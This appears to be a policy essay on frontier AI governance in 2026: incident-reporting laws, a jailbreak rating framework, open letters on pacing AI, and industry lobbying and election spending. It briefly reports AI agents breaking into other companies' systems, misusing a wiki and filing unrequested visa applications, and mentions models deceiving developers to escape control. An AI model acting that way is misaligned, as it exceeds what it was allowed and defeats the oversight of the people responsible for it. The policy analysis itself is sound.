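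The Frontier Model Forum has also begun to standardise how companies describe jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a way to score those that could help with cyberattacks. It combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste would score higher for ease of use than one that takes an expert a week, even if both produced the same malicious code.

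Such a scale could help officials too, because "serious jailbreak" means little if each company defines "serious" for itself. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It has invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them with its members. If a government later used the scale to decide which jailbreaks companies must report, the companies would have helped define their own duty. Officials should then at least check the scale against cases that the companies would rather not report.

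### Laws that require reports

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three American states that have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice explains how companies can comply.

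| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| To whom | California Office of Emergency Services | State authorities, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
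| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Yearly report from the new office | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
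| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify", an approach in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the state checks them.

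Checking compliance is the weaker part of SB 53. ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify that a company keeps its commitments. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may prove the most useful of these. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. As at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, insiders had seen trouble before the authorities did. SB 53 protects some employees who report such dangers, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of their reports.

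California concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Most kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk has led to harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape control can count without such harm, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

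This threshold excludes nearly all the near misses that people could learn from before a disaster. NASA collects pilots' reports of minor mistakes for that purpose. A legislator could still defend the threshold, because a new office that received thousands of minor reports might miss the important one.

The European code of practice goes further in one respect, giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a breach, but it is debatable whether the duty applied, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market and OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the agents. Anthropic's visa applications would probably fall outside all three laws, since they hurt no one and involved no break-in.

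No official count of the reports made under SB 53 is due before 2027. Because the reporting threshold is so high, a count of zero would be hard to interpret. It might mean that no incident met the threshold, or that a company did not report one that did.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. The field is small, and by the time the paper was published, one of its 13 authors had moved to Anthropic, two to Coefficient Giving and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. Such moves bring expertise to both the state and the companies it oversees.

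OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Supporters of voluntary sharing say it is faster and franker than any sharing a law could require. The best evidence comes from testing. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased safeguards and models that never refuse requests, and it took a day to fix the most alarming problem the Americans found. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. But it would be hard for any law to make engineers explain where they think the weak points are.

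Companies have a worse record on reporting incidents. OpenAI confirmed its agents' misuse of a German wiki only after a news report. Anthropic told the government about its models' visa applications one or two weeks after discovering them, when the earliest application was already five months old. That delay would probably have met California's deadline but missed New York's, had either law applied. A deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies for not looking very hard, because they cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Regulators could address this by requiring companies to search their test records regularly.

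Legal pressure has revealed more incidents. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI acknowledged about three times as many incidents to investigators as it had disclosed publicly. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation. But OpenAI had by then adopted a policy of disclosing incidents, and a less open company might have published none.

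Legal duties also apply to companies that don't volunteer. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act's reporting duty still applies to it. The White House accord, by contrast, covers only the six companies that signed it, none of them Chinese. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out of a voluntary scheme, as most makers of nanomaterials did, and its absence might matter more than the participation of all the others.

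A duty still has to be worth obeying. Take the company in the earlier example that would lose $10 million by disclosing an incident and $40 million if outsiders caught it hiding one, with a 10% chance of being caught. California's maximum fine for one violation would raise the expected cost of hiding from $4 million to

0.1 × ($40 million + $1 million) = $4.1 million,

which changes nothing. If the company had a turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, and the expected cost would be

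0.1 × ($40 million + $600 million) = $64 million.

Disclosing would then cost a company much less than staying silent. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and a California court might find several violations. Still, a fine that a large developer would barely notice has to deter mainly through publicity, and confidential reporting removes most of that publicity.

Heavy penalties can discourage candid reporting. If prosecutors can use a report against the company that made it, lawyers will write the reports, and engineers will put less in writing. Anthropic has already warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the same article, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong liability and regulation will reduce the risks,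 because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. He is right about who bears the consequences, but that does not mean every reported near miss should lead to a lawsuit.

Lawmakers could require companies to report break-ins, stolen weights and models that evade control, but leave the details of joint testing to agreement, as long as no company can refuse to be tested at all. They could set large fines for hiding incidents and give companies some protection when they promptly report a near miss. Sending incident reports to more than one body, such as both a state and a federal office, would make it harder for any single government to suppress them.

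## AI companies in public debate and lawmaking

AI companies also try to influence the laws that will apply to them. They warn the public about dangers, sign joint commitments, advise officials on draft rules and spend money on elections. These four activities work differently, though critics often treat them all as lobbying.

AI companies can warn the public about risks, which informs people but binds nobody. They can also sign commitments, and outsiders can later check whether they kept them. When companies advise officials on a draft law, they can supply technical detail that the officials lack, though the officials can still reject the advice. Election spending doesn't inform officials about the risks, but it can change who holds office and which votes they are afraid to cast. A company can do all four at once, and its efforts sometimes conflict.

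### What AI employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would build better AI systems. AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it, they wrote. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

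Signatories of an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

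OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, so it was not only a protest by worried staff against their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not propose a law, a deadline, a maximum speed, or a test for deciding when to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

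They turned to the government because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each expect a profit of $4 billion if both race and $6 billion if both slow down, because slowing down makes a ruinous accident less likely. If only one slows down, it makes $1 billion and its rival makes $8 billion. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, making $8 billion instead of $6 billion if the other slows down and $4 billion instead of $1 billion if the other races. So both race, and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had slowed down.

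A fine would change this if racing cost a company more than $3 billion on average. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than

$3 billion / 0.5 = $6 billion,

but if they caught 90%, about $3.3 billion would be enough. An agreement to slow down would depend on someone being able to detect a secret training run, and nobody can build that ability in a week. This is a good reason to develop the tools early, even for someone who doubts that they will ever be needed.

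### Who signed, and who thought it too weak

The number of signatures is impressive but does not show what most employees think. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July that compares the number of signatories from each company with the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
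|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many of the 96% who did not sign may never have seen the statement, and the LinkedIn figures include people in sales and recruitment. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Anthropic's employees signed at five times the rate of Google's, perhaps because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, or because it is easy to sign something your chief executive has signed. Mowshowitz does not list Google or Meta as endorsing the statement, so a signature from an employee of either may be better evidence of the signer's own opinion. He noticed hardly any signatories from xAI.

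Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the signatories' wording was much too soft. They begin by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean either a model that escapes from a test or machines that replace humanity.

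Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but thinks the signatories were right to use it because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer names. That is probably true, but the ambiguity means that two people who signed the same sentence could disagree completely about when to use the tools. The companies will face that question later, when slowing down would cost them money.

### The letter defending open models

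Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, another group of companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. The letter had 25 signatories at first, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. By early August, Willison counted 235 companies, and OpenAI had joined. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

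The signatories argue that open models increase competition, give customers control over their own data, and let many researchers look for flaws. They admit that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

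The argument that publishing a model's weights helps research is good. A university group that has downloaded a model does not need the developer's permission to test it, and the developer cannot close its account when the results are embarrassing. OpenAI's outside investigators had neither advantage. The argument that open release helps defenders is weaker, because a developer could give hospitals and power companies access to a strong model without publishing the weights. Open release is cheaper and reaches defenders nobody thought of, but it also reaches attackers, who can remove the safeguards.

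Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. According to Willison, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, but he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. Microsoft and the other signatories call distillation a widely used technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying.

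Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run models on. Anthropic sells access to models that it does not release, so a rival that copies them cheaply is a direct threat. A legislator therefore learns more from the reasons these companies give than from their opinions, though their business interests do not make any of them wrong.

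The two letters do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI endorsed one and signed the other, and a government could prepare to slow down the most advanced training without banning downloads of today's models. The letters would conflict later, because if an agreement to slow down covered only closed models, developers of open models could catch up and release one that nobody could withdraw.

### How Washington responded

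Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The administration was already slowing some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. The government had few published rules for these interventions, so companies had both commercial and safety reasons to want a clearer system.

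On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

In September, Amodei went further than the July statement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly agreed.

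President Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising AI dangers that he said "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump also described himself as the only guardrail AI needs.

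Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September, but according to Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, Trump still thought that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. Two days later Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains commitments on controls and audits but none on speed.

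The signatories had asked for an international effort, which Trump resisted more than anything else they asked for. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Without China, the companies would be asking Trump to slow down only the American side, which is what he says he fears.

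### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep the testing promise without any outside testing if it decided that such testing was never appropriate. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, because if an incident later became public, people could find out whether the company had warned the others.

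OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither document covers all five companies, and a company can choose the one it finds more comfortable. The accord's signatories have at least agreed to some dates since September. The same could happen with the Paris Call if the countries that signed it ask for a timetable.

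### Helping to write the rules

Companies have had more influence on detailed rules in the European Union, where they helped prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

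Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access. The experts held separate workshops for developers, while civil society groups were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code is mainly addressed to developers, who would have to carry out its measures and knew which ones were practical. It also promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

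That is a reasonable argument for consulting developers, but not for consulting them separately. A company that wrongly calls a test impossible is more likely to be corrected if an independent engineer is in the room. Minutes of a private meeting help, but others can read them only after it has ended.

Campaigners were also unhappy with the content. A draft in March 2025 moved several risks, including some to fundamental rights, to a list that was optional for developers to consider. Developers still had to consider loss of control and help with biological weapons. Someone who worries mainly about extreme risks might agree with the experts' priorities, but a group that campaigns against discrimination could fairly say that its concerns had been downgraded.

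Meta refused to sign the finished code and complained that it went beyond the AI Act. Meta is one of the largest developers, and it probably would have signed if developers had controlled the drafting. But developers could still have weakened the text without getting everything they wanted. Testing this would require comparing the successive drafts with what each company had asked for, and identifying which changes the experts made for their own reasons.

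In the United States, companies have published their own proposals. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the blueprint's list of duties is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, officials cannot compare companies' reports until someone has decided what the reports must contain. If Congress adopted the list without meeting those prerequisites, companies could comply on paper for years before anyone could tell whether they were safe.

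Amodei published principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and audits, the pacing of frontier development, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees. Such access would go well beyond the six days that OpenAI gave its outside investigators.

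These principles give the public much more to judge than the July statement did. If Congress takes up a bill that contains them, Anthropic will have to support it, oppose it or ask for changes, and people can compare that response with the principles it wrote.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders spent heavily to influence the November 2026 elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

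The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light national rules in place of stricter state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

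On these figures, opponents of strict regulation had

($125 million + $65 million) / $20 million = 9.5

times as much as Anthropic gave to the other side. The real ratio was probably different, because Public First Action had other donors and all these groups could raise more before the vote. Some of Leading the Future's money also came from investors and not from AI companies.

One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against one sponsor can discourage many other legislators from proposing similar laws, whether or not the sponsor loses, because they can see that they might be targeted too. Voters may never notice that the spending is about AI, since a campaign group can run advertisements that only discuss other issues, such as immigration or taxes.

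Brockman's donations are in tension with OpenAI's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone can want national tools for slowing AI development and also dislike a patchwork of state laws, but only the state laws exist now, so a campaign against them leaves less regulation in the meantime.

Anthropic's spending supports stricter rules, which may make it more acceptable to people who want those rules, but a company is still paying to help choose the people who will regulate it. Anthropic could reply, correctly in the short run, that if it gave nothing, only opponents of stricter rules would be spending money to influence legislators. Limits on such spending would solve the problem for both sides.

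### How much to believe the warnings

People who take the companies' warnings seriously point out that the warnings go against the companies' commercial interests. Businesses rarely announce that their next product might be impossible to control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement between such bitter rivals is striking and that people should pay attention.

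Signing a statement costs very little, though. Take an employee with $5 million of shares in an AI company. If a slowdown would cut their value by 10%, and one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by as much as 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is

0.001 × 10% × $5 million = $500.

Many people would give an endorsement just to feel they had done the right thing, and a few might gain more in reputation than they lost by it. Actions that cost real money are better evidence. Altman said on a podcast that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which must have cost the company far more than any endorsement would.

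Some critics think the warnings are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. But such advertising would be risky, because California quotes OpenAI's publications in its lawsuit against the company, and customers may hesitate to give their files to a system whose maker says it might become uncontrollable. The explanation also does not account for the many independent scientists who had the same worries before they had anything to sell.

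Karpf's main objection is that a slowdown could protect the companies already ahead, and he describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. That would depend on how the slowdown was designed. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule halved everyone's speed, the rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead would double. If the rule instead set a ceiling on all models, the leader would have to stop there while the rival caught up, and the lead would disappear. The July signatories did not say which kind of rule they wanted. A leading company that argued for a ceiling would be giving up its lead, so its support would deserve more weight.

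The other common complaint is that companies talk about future dangers to postpone binding rules. The evidence for this is mixed. Birhane and colleagues often found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in coverage of the EU's AI Act. In 2026 that claim came mostly from Trump, not from the heads of the AI companies, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law. Yet all the commitments that companies signed in the autumn were voluntary, and most of the known election money went to opposing strict rules.

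Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts help to explain how both can be true. Open advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews, and agenda-setting came up in slightly more. A company that sets the agenda does not need to win every argument about a bill, because it has already influenced which problems the bill addresses. The experts also feared rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

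*Pacing the Frontier* succeeded as agenda-setting of this kind. Within two months the president, the Speaker of the House and much of the press were arguing about whether to slow AI down. That may be the most important question there is, but by drawing attention to it, the signatories also drew attention away from questions that would have cost their employers money sooner, such as who is liable when an agent breaks into another company's computers.

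The interviews date from early 2024, which is old for this field. They record what informed outsiders suspected, but they cannot show which laws would have been different without the companies' involvement.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. The public may therefore doubt both a company's warning of a danger and a president's claim that the danger is imaginary. Legislators could ask for the internal test results behind a company's warning and have people who are not paid by any AI company examine them.
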